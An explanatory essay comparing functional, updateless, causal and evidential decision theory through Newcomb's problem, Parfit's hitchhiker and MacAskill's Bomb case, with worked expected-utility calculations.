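# Functional decision theory and self-sacrifice in Newcomb-style cases

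## How the decision theories choose

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two theories of rational choice that philosophers mostly debate, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). FDT is most similar to updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of the same online discussions. Oddly, in some thought experiments an agent who follows FDT accepts a loss, occasionally even death, despite knowing that any benefit the loss could have brought has already been either gained or lost.

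Whether it can be rational to harm oneself, knowing that the harm will bring one nothing, depends on what "bring" covers. The theories disagree about whether to count only what an act causes, or also what it is a sign of, or also what comes of being the sort of agent who acts that way. The cases that expose this disagreement descend from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In each case, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the situation accordingly.

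### Utility and probability

The four theories share most of their method. An agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. It rates an uncertain prospect by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If utility is measured in dollars, a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $500 has an expected utility of $50. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars throughout, and the figures below do the same.

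The convention also applies to things that aren't sold, such as an agent's life. If an agent values its life at $1,000,000, a 1% risk of death counts as an expected loss of $10,000, and the agent should take that risk for any sure gain above $10,000. In a thought experiment, the author chooses the figure and can make the agent value its life, or having been born, as highly as the case requires.

The other tool is conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability that A is true. In terms of counting, it is the share of A-cases in which B is also true.

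The theories disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating an act's expected utility. To evaluate an act, an agent must imagine performing it and decide what else to imagine changing along with it.

### The opaque Newcomb problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. She has already made her forecast and left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

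Suppose 1,000 people have been through this, half of them one-boxers and half two-boxers. At 99% accuracy for both groups, 495 of the 500 one-boxers found the million, and so did 5 of the 500 two-boxers. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is therefore 0.99, and given two-boxing 0.01. The expected utilities follow:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

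EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, which is to say the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. As a formula:

EDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of each, and x is what the agent has observed. An EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate than 99%. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever 1,000,000r > 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, which is true for any r above 50.05%.

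A CDT agent can accept every number in that calculation and still take both boxes. The million is in box B or it isn't, and no choice made now will move it. Let p be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing then yields p × $1,000,000 in expectation and two-boxing yields the same plus $1,000, whatever p happens to be. CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

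CDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means supposing that the agent's act is set to a, that everything the act causes changes to match, and that everything else stays the same. The contents of box B stay the same because the act doesn't cause them.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, a defence of CDT, explains why a causalist would ignore a correlation as strong as 99%, using a simpler case with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. If the predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, both hold $100; if she expected Righty, both hold $10. The agent is certain that the forecast is accurate. Under EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so an EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take Lefty, even though both boxes hold the same amount. Gallow argues that the agent controls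 its own confidence that the boxes hold $100, and mistakes this for control over the money. He suggests taking the view of a friend who can see inside. Whether the friend sees $100 in both boxes or $10 in both, she watches the agent pay for something it could have had free.

An FDT agent would also pay for Lefty, because the forecast tracks its decision, so the onlooker's complaint applies to FDT as much as to EDT. When the stakes are higher and the agent itself can see into the boxes, this becomes the main complaint against FDT's self-sacrificing verdicts.

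### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causal decision theorists that EDT is wrong to count every correlation. But they think CDT makes the opposite mistake by ignoring a connection that is real but not causal. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that each add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but it makes no sense to suppose that one calculator showed a different sum while the other still showed 7336, unless one of them was broken. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the calculators to differ in design, as long as they compute the same function.

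They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems stand in it when they compute the same function, so that supposing a different output for one means supposing it for the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case: a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else had the calculator shown something else. Coincidence is excluded. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. (Philosophers dispute when two systems really run the same algorithm, and the definition alone won't settle it.)

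A good predictor stands to the agent roughly as one calculator stands to the other. She need not share the agent's way of thinking; she needs an accurate model of it, and when she consults the model she gets the answer the agent will get. FDT is the view that one should choose the output of one's decision function that would have the best expected result wherever that function is computed, the predictor's model included. Writing F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function when it observes x, the rule is:

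FDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) draws the same contrast with the older theories. An agent following functional decision theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcomes, while agents following the older theories ask about a physical act.

### An FDT calculation, step by step

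Yudkowsky and Soares work the opaque Newcomb problem through for an FDT agent they name Fiona.

1. Fiona draws up a model of her situation. One node in it stands for the output of her decision function. Arrows lead from that node to her own act and to the predictor's forecast, and from the forecast to the contents of box B. A separate variable records whether the forecast is accurate, with probability 0.99.
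2. She sets the output node to "one-box" and follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing. The forecast becomes "one-box" too, except in the 1% of cases where the predictor slips. Box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected utility is $990,000.
3. She sets the node to "two-box" instead. Now box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected utility is $11,000.
4. She outputs the better of the two, and takes one box.

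Fiona's totals match EDT's, but she calculated them differently. An EDT agent takes the 0.99 from the statistics of past players, whatever explains the correlation. Fiona's 0.99 comes from an arrow in her model, which she would not have drawn if the correlation had nothing to do with anyone computing her decision.

After step 4, Fiona is nearly certain that she will one-box, and so about 99% sure that the million is there. She still does not take the extra $1,000, because two-boxing would be another output of the same function. To consider it, she has to suppose that her decision function returns "two-box", and under that supposition the predictor very probably foresaw it. When she imagines her decision changing, she imagines a good forecast of it changing too, without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

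This supposition is the weakest part of the theory. If F returns "one-box" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only if someone gives the agent a graph of what depends on what. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that by ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would then follow that if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the box would have been both empty and holding a million. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reports an argument that no probability function could represent such suppositions, because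 any probability function must assign probability 1 to logical facts and what they entail. *Operationalizing FDT* is a later attempt to define the missing operation. In most standard cases one can work around the gap, since the author stipulates that the forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. Without that stipulation, FDT gives no definite verdict.

### What the agent sees

In the opaque problem, the agent has not seen whether the million is there. But an agent who faces self-sacrifice usually has seen how things turned out, and its choice then depends almost entirely on whether FDT lets it use that knowledge.

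EDT and CDT condition on an observation x. In their formulas, x appears to the right of the conditioning bar, so any possibility that conflicts with x drops out of the sum. FDT does not update on x in this ordinary sense. In its formula, x appears only inside F(x), so the observation determines which output of the decision function is being chosen but does not change the probabilities of the possible situations.

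Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect with the transparent Newcomb problem, a variant they take from Gary Drescher. The agent can now see inside both boxes, and the predictor has filled box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that box B contains the million. EDT and CDT agents then take both boxes, because two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

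Fiona, who sees the same full box, first supposes that her output on seeing a full box is "one-box". With probability 0.99, the predictor got this right and filled the box, so she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, it erred and left the box empty, in which case she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,010. She then supposes that her output is "two-box". With probability 0.99, the predictor got this right and left the box empty, so she gets $1,000. With probability 0.01, it erred and filled the box, so she gets $1,001,000. Her expected payoff is $11,000. She therefore takes only the full box, leaving the $1,000 she can see in the other.

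Under FDT, an agent who can see a million in the box still assigns a 99% probability to the box being empty, on the supposition that she two-boxes. Schwarz's restatement of the theory makes this explicit. What the agent sees in the box is irrelevant, and her choice depends on what would be in it if FDT recommended one-boxing or two-boxing.

The 2017 paper is slightly inconsistent about whether an agent conditions on what she sees. In one passage Yudkowsky and Soares allow her world-model to be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far", and one displayed formula for the transparent problem includes the observation of a full box. But their arithmetic shows that Fiona does not condition on seeing the box full, because it gives some probability to an empty box under both suppositions. If she did condition on it, two-boxing would win by $1,000.

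An FDT agent still learns from observation. Its output can depend on what it observes, so Fiona can take one box when she sees the million and two when she doesn't. Her model also contains facts she must have learned, such as the predictor's track record. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule for which past observations belong in the background model and which count as x. The sorting is obvious for boxes of money, but much less obvious for the agent's own existence, which in some of the harder cases depends on a forecast or on someone else's use of the same theory.

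### Updateless decision theory

UDT makes the refusal to condition explicit. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. UDT is the view that one should follow the policy that looks best from one's prior beliefs, even after observing which situation one is in. A policy here is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe. Writing π for a policy and h for a complete history of the world:

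UDT: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(h | π) · U(h), then perform π(x)

McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that UDT's maximisation does not depend on any input, so the algorithm can do it once, remember the winning policy, and look up what to do from then on. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide UDT into two ideas: selecting policies rather than acts, and supposing a change in an algorithm's output rather than in one physical act. FDT shares the second idea and gets much of the effect of the first by not conditioning.

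The transparent Newcomb problem offers four policies, and a UDT agent ranks all of them before it looks at the boxes:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

Fiona, seeing a full box, only needed to choose the entry in the left-hand column, and she filled in the middle one with what she expected to do in front of an empty box. The two procedures give the same result here. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalization of UDT. One difference may matter more than these remarks suggest. Dai's X includes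 everything the agent has ever observed, so UDT treats none of it as background. FDT's formula, as it stands, allows for an agent that has already built some facts into its model and does not condition on the rest.

### Judging acts and judging policies

Act evaluation judges a choice by its consequences in the situation at hand, while policy evaluation judges it by how well its rule does across all the situations that might have arisen. When an agent faces two full boxes, taking both is better by $1,000 under act evaluation, and leaving box A behind is better by $979,010 under policy evaluation. Both sides accept these figures. A causalist can agree that one-boxers will be richer on average, and would gladly bind herself to one-box if offered the chance before the forecast.

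Yudkowsky and Soares build on that concession. If it is rational to commit oneself in advance, they argue, it should be rational to act as though one had, with no need for the ceremony of binding oneself. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who conditions on what it sees, by selecting the policy that conditioning would produce, while the reverse does not hold. This is correct, but it shows only that policy selection can't do worse by the standard of the agent's beliefs before it looked. Whether that standard still binds an agent who has looked is the point at issue. Schwarz denies it. Taking the situation as given, he notes, the two-boxer in the transparent problem does better whether the box turns out to be full or empty; an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might reasonably ask a different question. (Whether FDT agents really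 do end up better off over a lifetime is itself contested.)

Some readers conclude that the two camps are talking past each other. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* develops that view and argues that this is why the dispute persists. This explains how people can agree on all the numbers and still disagree. It doesn't fully resolve the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond recommending that agents commit beforehand. They hold that even an agent who never committed to anything, and who is looking at the million now, should leave the $1,000.

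Leaving the $1,000 has no causal benefit in either version of Newcomb's problem. In the opaque version, it gives the agent evidence that the other box contains the million. In the transparent version, she can already see the million, and the only remaining point in favor of the sacrifice is that agents who make it usually find the box full. Even that point is missing when a person burns $1,000 alone in a room, with no predictor and no copy of herself anywhere. Only the fire depends on her decision function, and all four theories recommend keeping the money. A defender of FDT therefore has to identify, for each sacrifice, something of value that depends on what the agent's algorithm outputs in some situation that might have arisen. An opponent can grant that there is such a thing and still deny that it gives any reason to an agent who already knows she is not in that situation.

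## Paying the driver after the rescue

The mildest self-sacrifice case costs the agent $1,000, and his own life depends on his algorithm. A driver finds him dying in the desert and offers him a ride to the city if he promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to her. She won't be able to make him pay, but she is extraordinarily good at detecting lies and leaves behind anyone whose promise she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes him and drives him to the city, where he is safe whether or not he pays. Should he pay her?

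### From Parfit's desert to the $1,000 version

The example goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, the narrator's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, leaving him stranded but not dying. He offers the only other driver there a great reward for taking him home, payable when they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie he tells. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, so the narrator spends the night in the desert.

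Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide, there and then, to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do, and this man knows he won't pay when the moment comes. If he can decide to pay, he is no longer someone who is never self-denying.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the traveller counts his death as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions, and makes both driver and traveller perfectly selfish. He remarks that this driver, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, has an understandable motive. The driver will give the ride if he profits from it, and he doesn't want to go to court for his money.

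### What each policy costs

Reaching the city with all his money counts as zero for the traveller. The driver catches 99% of liars, but that figure doesn't cover how often she disbelieves an honest man. The simplest assumption is that she does so 1% of the time.

| Policy in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | reaches the city, loses $1,000 | dies, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
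| Refuse | dies, loses $1,000,000 | reaches the city, loses nothing | $990,000 |

The payer's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, of which $10,000 comes from the 1% chance that the driver misjudges him. His expected loss is still $979,010 less than the refuser's.

These totals depend on the stipulated million. To see how much, replace it with an unknown value of survival, V. Paying then loses 990 + 0.01V in expectation and refusing loses 0.99V, so paying is the better policy when:

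0.99V > 990 + 0.01V, which means V > 990 / 0.98, or about $1,010.

A traveller who values his life at $5,000 should therefore adopt the policy of paying. One who values it at $900 should keep his money and accept that the driver will probably leave him. With a perfect driver, the threshold would be exactly $1,000, the price of the ride, but her mistakes raise it to about $1,010. The assumption about honest travellers hardly matters, because the threshold is still about $1,010 if she always believes them.

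The same method works for other drivers and other prices. Let a be the probability that the driver takes a traveller who would pay, b the probability that she takes one who wouldn't, and c the price. Paying is the better policy when (a − b)V > ac. The left side is the improvement in the traveller's chance of rescue times the value of rescue to him, and the right side is the amount he expects to pay. If V is $1,000,000, c is $1,000, and the driver is equally accurate with travellers who would pay and those who wouldn't, she only has to be right slightly more than 50% of the time. Yudkowsky argues informally that paying is better even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, as long as the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000.

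If the traveller values his life (V) at $1,000,000 and meets the 99% driver, a policy of paying does better than refusing at any price up to about $989,900. The case seems mild only because its stated price is so low. At $900,000, the paying policy would still do better, though the traveller, once safe, would have to hand over most of what his life is worth to him.

### Why the theories divide in the city

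V, the value the traveller places on his life, does not affect what CDT and EDT recommend at the cash machine. Both theories condition on his already being in the city, where he survives whether or not he pays. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so both recommend refusing, even if he values his life at a billion dollars.

In the opaque Newcomb problem, EDT takes only one box because doing so is good news about what that box holds. Here the traveller already knows he has been rescued, so paying can't give him any more good news about it. But an EDT or CDT traveller knows while still in the desert that he won't pay once rescued, so he can't honestly promise to. Yudkowsky and Soares assume he is smart enough to know this about himself. They need this assumption because a CDT traveller who wrongly believed he would pay could make the promise sincerely, get the ride, and then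 keep the $1,000.

FDT requires a second system, besides the traveller at the cash machine, whose behaviour depends on the same decision function. In Newcomb's problem that system was the predictor's model of the agent, and in the desert it is the traveller's own expectation of what he will do. Yudkowsky explains that the output of the traveller's algorithm in the city determines both whether he pays and what he knows in the desert about whether he will pay. The driver reads that knowledge from his face.

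When an FDT traveller at the cash machine supposes that his decision function returns "refuse", he must also suppose that he foresaw the refusal and that the driver probably noticed, in which case he is very likely dead. His expected loss is $990,000 if he refuses and $10,990 if he pays, so he pays. A UDT traveller reaches the same decision more directly. He follows the policy that is best according to his prior beliefs, which is to pay if he observes that he is in the city, and he doesn't redo the calculation after making that observation.

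Both results hold only if the traveller does not treat his arrival as a fixed fact. If he built it into his background model, refusing to pay would carry no risk, and FDT would recommend refusing, as CDT and EDT do.

### The same choice with two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert story gives the payoffs of the Newcomb problem. Reaching the city and paying becomes $1,000,000, the payoff for taking only the full box. Reaching the city and refusing becomes $1,001,000, the contents of both boxes. Death becomes $1,000, the contents of box A when box B is empty. Adding the same sum to every outcome can't change which policy is better, and the gap between them is $979,010 in both problems.

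The two games don't match exactly, because an agent who sees an empty box still has a choice, while a traveller left in the desert has none. The numbers agree only if that agent takes the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also treats the games as equivalent and notes that FDT does better when the boxes are transparent than when box B is opaque. The average gain is $10, because the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty 1% of the time, and the agent can then see the mistake and take the $1,000.

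The equivalence depends on the predictor forecasting what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. She makes this forecast for every agent, including those who will never see two full boxes, just as the driver judges how every traveller would behave in the city, including those she leaves behind. An agent who would take both boxes will usually find box B empty, so the choice that cost it the million, taking two full boxes, happens only in the predictor's model.

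The predictor could not simply forecast what the agent will do, because that may depend on whether box B is full. An agent might take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. If the predictor fills B, this agent takes both boxes, and the predictor should have left B empty. If the predictor leaves B empty, the agent takes only B, and the predictor should have filled it. Schwarz states the case loosely here, saying that the demon puts in the million if she has predicted that the participant will take only B.

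Changing the predictor's condition for filling box B can also change the sacrifice the best policy requires. Suppose she filled B only if she expected the agent to take B alone whatever it saw. The best policy would then be to take B alone even when it was empty, which is worth $990,000 in expectation. No other policy is worth more than $11,000. But 1% of the time, an agent following the best policy would find B empty, take it anyway, and leave behind the $1,000 in the other box. UDT recommends this policy, as does the version of FDT that selects whole policies.

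Some philosophers think the traveller should pay and also that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing. One story makes death vivid and the other makes the money vivid, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude such intuitions deserve little trust. But the equivalence of the two cases doesn't show which answer is right. Someone certain that an agent should take both full boxes can infer that a perfectly selfish traveller should refuse to pay, and that paying seemed rational only because it is decent.

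### The rescue is already certain

The obvious objection to paying is that the traveller has already received what he would be paying for. Schwarz makes this objection about a man facing blackmail, for whom not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". Likewise, a traveller already in the city can choose only whether to keep his $1,000, not whether to be rescued.

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that the driver would never have taken a non-payer to town, so it is irrelevant that the traveller is already there. (The post gives the same reply in a harsher case, where the agent can see a bomb in the box it should take according to FDT.) This is nearly true of travellers in general. The driver brings about 990 of every 1,000 travellers who would pay to the city, and about 10 of every 1,000 who would refuse, so almost everyone at the cash machine is a payer. But each refuser who reaches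 the city is $1,000 better off than the payers there.

If the driver never made mistakes, no refusers would reach the city, and a traveller who found himself there could infer that he was going to pay. The objection would then concern something that never happens. Her 1% error rate makes refusal possible while barely affecting the comparison between policies, so both sides can take the same ten refusers as support for their view. Causalists say these people chose well at the cash machine, while defenders of FDT say they were lucky to survive a policy that killed the other 990.

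Schwarz also objects that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. This happens here if the driver predicts perfectly. To evaluate refusing to pay at the cash machine, the traveller imagines dying in the desert, where he never gets the chance to refuse. A defender can answer that the traveller is choosing what his decision function returns, and that he already used the same function in the desert when he asked himself whether he would pay. This answer depends on supposing that the function returns a given output, and FDT's proponents have not yet defined what that supposition means.

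### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose the driver carries an enforceable contract. If the traveller can sign it before she makes up her mind, he should sign even under CDT, because signing causes her to trust him. By the time he reaches the cash machine, he has already been rescued, so paying can't cause the rescue. With the figures above, it would be worth paying up to $979,010 for the chance to sign. The contract also removes the difficult choice in the city, since he has to pay whatever theory he follows.

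An agent has to bind itself early enough, and CDT and EDT disagree about how early. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers an agent who, after the predictor has prepared the transparent boxes but before looking at them, can put $1,001 in escrow and get it back only by taking just one box. Taking both boxes would then gain $1,000 but forfeit $1,001, so the agent would take one. CDT rejects the escrow because the escrow can't change what is in the boxes. EDT's formula seems to favour it, because having committed is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw a one-boxer, although the post's author had trouble deriving this result. Once the agent has looked and seen the million, both theories would reject the escrow.

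Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar point against EDT. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off, yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. This objection doesn't apply to CDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold.

Their argument from commitment, that an act worth committing to in advance is also worth performing without the commitment, is aimed at CDT as well. Parfit had already rejected a similar principle, that if it would be rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on the motive can't be irrational. In his counterexample, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, and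 reversing its effects while the robber is still there would be irrational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. The same applies to the traveller, on the theory that a person should do whatever is best for himself. He should make himself trustworthy if he can, but he acts irrationally when he then pays the driver.

The drug is an imperfect parallel to FDT. It makes the man behave wildly in general, and the robber reacts to his visible condition. The driver instead reacts to a forecast of one act, which FDT recommends only because so much depends on the forecast. But Parfit has another argument that doesn't rely on the drug. According to the self-interest theory, people should come to believe that it can be rational to keep a promise at a loss. If the theory is true, that belief is false, however useful it is. If the theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support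 the belief. The same reasoning applies to CDT, so the fact that it recommends becoming a payer doesn't by itself show that paying is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need another premise. They rely most on the claim that FDT agents get more utility, which critics contest. They also argue that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it advises agents to stop using it for future problems of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

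A traveller's character can also commit him to paying, as a contract would. Yudkowsky grants that his readers would keep the promise because they are honest, and asks them to imagine being ideally selfish instead. The theories' disagreement about whether to pay in the city depends on that stipulation. If cheating his rescuer would bother the traveller more than losing $1,000, all four theories recommend paying, and he can honestly say in the desert that he will. Schwarz would rather build agents that follow CDT and care about other people. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objects that this replaces the problem with an easier one, like fixing a chess program by defining the opening position as a win. Schwarz concedes that his considerate CDT agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

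## Taking the box with the bomb

Parfit's traveller pays $1,000 in the city because his life depended on his being willing to. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill reverses these stakes in a case he calls Bomb, where the agent gives up its life although only $100 depended on its being willing to. Critics and defenders of FDT have argued over the case ever since.

### The two boxes

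An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She also left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. It has a happy life, and it knows that it will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice.

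CDT and EDT both recommend Right, because they take the bomb as given and losing $100 is better than burning. FDT recommends Left. The agent first supposes that its decision function returns "Left". The predictor's simulation ran the same function, so under this supposition it also returned "Left", the predictor put no bomb in the box, and the agent keeps its $100. If the agent instead supposes that the function returns "Right", there is a bomb in Left and it has to pay the $100. UDT also recommends Left. MacAskill stresses that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that it will burn.

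Most of the details close off a way of explaining the verdict away:

| Detail | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The boxes are open and a note reports the forecast | Taking Left as a gamble on its being empty |
| The predictor is long dead | Bargaining with her or influencing her |
| She ran a simulation of the agent | The reply that her forecast has nothing to do with the agent's decision function |
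| She errs once in a trillion trillion times | The reply that taking Left is too risky as a policy |
| The agent is the last person in the universe | Dying for someone else's sake, or to keep a reputation |
| Nobody will predict its choices again | Keeping up a habit that will pay off later |
| It has a happy life | Being indifferent to death |

As a concession to FDT, MacAskill has the predictor in Bomb simulate the agent, which makes the link between agent and forecast as tight as he can so that FDT has to take it into account. Elsewhere in the piece, he points out that a predictor could instead go by something as crude as nationality, if Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two. FDT would then treat the forecast as a mere correlation and recommend the same act as CDT.

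The predictor's error rate has to be tiny for Left to be a good policy, but it can't be zero. If the predictor never made mistakes, nobody who would take Left could see a bomb there, and MacAskill would be asking what to do in an impossible situation.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses the case to defend a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the utility of each option should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty and isn't needed when there is none. The agent in Bomb knows that taking Left will kill them and that taking Right will lose them $100. FDT recommends Left, so it violates a principle that MacAskill regards as a constraint on any plausible decision theory.

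Many people who treat beliefs as probabilities would deny that the agent can be certain the bomb is real. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty anyway. Arithmetic supports the point about near-certainty. Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000,000 and gives the bomb a probability q of being real. Taking Left then has an expected loss of q × $1,000,000, which is more than $100 whenever q is above 1 in 10,000. Even an agent that was 99.9% sure the bomb it saw was not real should pay the $100, provided it is allowed to use what it sees.

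In the milder cases, Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the traveller at the cash machine should keep his money and that an agent looking at two full boxes should take both. Several people who commented on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* therefore complained that MacAskill, by relying on the principle, assumed what he set out to show. One of them, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, responded by describing a bet. A good predictor offers to toss a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if it calls the toss correctly and owes $1 if it doesn't. Nobody enforces the debt, but the predictor pays the $2 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $1 after losing.

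If her forecasts are accurate, an agent that is willing to pay gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays, because by the time it owes the dollar it knows how the coin fell. It therefore never collects either, and gains nothing. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear deterrence. A country that has just suffered a devastating first strike may gain nothing by striking back, but if its enemies know that it would therefore hold back, it can't deter them.

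A causalist can accept these consequences and say that the agent that lost the toss should keep its dollar, and is unlucky to live among people who can predict it so well. But anyone who thinks that the agent should pay the dollar, or that the traveller should pay the $1,000, already rejects Guaranteed Payoffs, so the principle alone can't persuade them. For them, the argument from Bomb has to rest on how much the agent loses and how little it could have gained.

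### How much a life has to be worth

Let V be the agent's loss in dollars if it dies. Assume for now that the predictor simulates an agent who sees the bomb, and that an agent who finds Left empty takes it.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | finds Left empty, loses nothing | burns, loses V | V × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | finds a bomb, pays $100 | finds Left empty, loses nothing | just under $100 |

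Taking Left is the better policy when:

V × 10⁻²⁴ < 100, which means V < 100 / 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶.

This is $100 trillion trillion, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Heighn, a defender of FDT, gives this figure in both *Defending Functional Decision Theory* and *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*. The exact threshold is $100 lower, because someone who would take Right will occasionally find Left empty and pay nothing.

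Heighn sets V, the value of the agent's life, at $1,000,000. The expected loss from a policy of taking Left is then $10⁻¹⁸, compared with almost exactly $100 for taking Right. Raising V to a trillion dollars increases the expected loss from Left to only a trillionth of a dollar. Any ordinary valuation of life is far below the threshold, so FDT recommends that the agent take the box with the bomb.

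The result depends just as heavily on the predictor's accuracy. At V = $1,000,000, taking Left is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 10,000 predictions. With the 99% predictor from Newcomb's problem, the expected loss would be $10,000 for a policy of taking Left and $99 for a policy of taking Right, so FDT would recommend Right, as CDT and EDT do. MacAskill therefore needs a superhumanly accurate predictor for FDT to recommend burning to save $100.

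An agent that gives its life unbounded value also takes Right under all four theories, however good the predictor is. Even one chance in a trillion trillion of an unlimited loss is an unlimited expected loss, which saving $100 can't offset. But such an agent also couldn't cross a street to collect money, however large the sum. If every act carries some risk of death, every act has an unlimited expected loss, and expected utility no longer ranks them. The agent could instead minimize its chance of death and consider money only when choosing between equally safe acts. That rule gives a clear answer in Bomb, but hardly anyone follows it, since people cross streets on small errands at a much greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion.

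### Money at the end of the universe

A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that the last person in the universe has nowhere to spend $100. If the money is worthless, the agent loses nothing of value by taking Right and has no reason to risk burning to keep it, however accurate the predictor is. The reader added that the agent might even be glad to lose the money, since banknotes could be a nuisance to carry.

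Heighn conceded that the money would be worthless and asked readers to assume that Right comes with some drawback the agent values at $100, just as its life has a value in dollars. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* supplies such a drawback by putting a glitter bomb in Right, so an agent that takes Right spends hours cleaning its living room.

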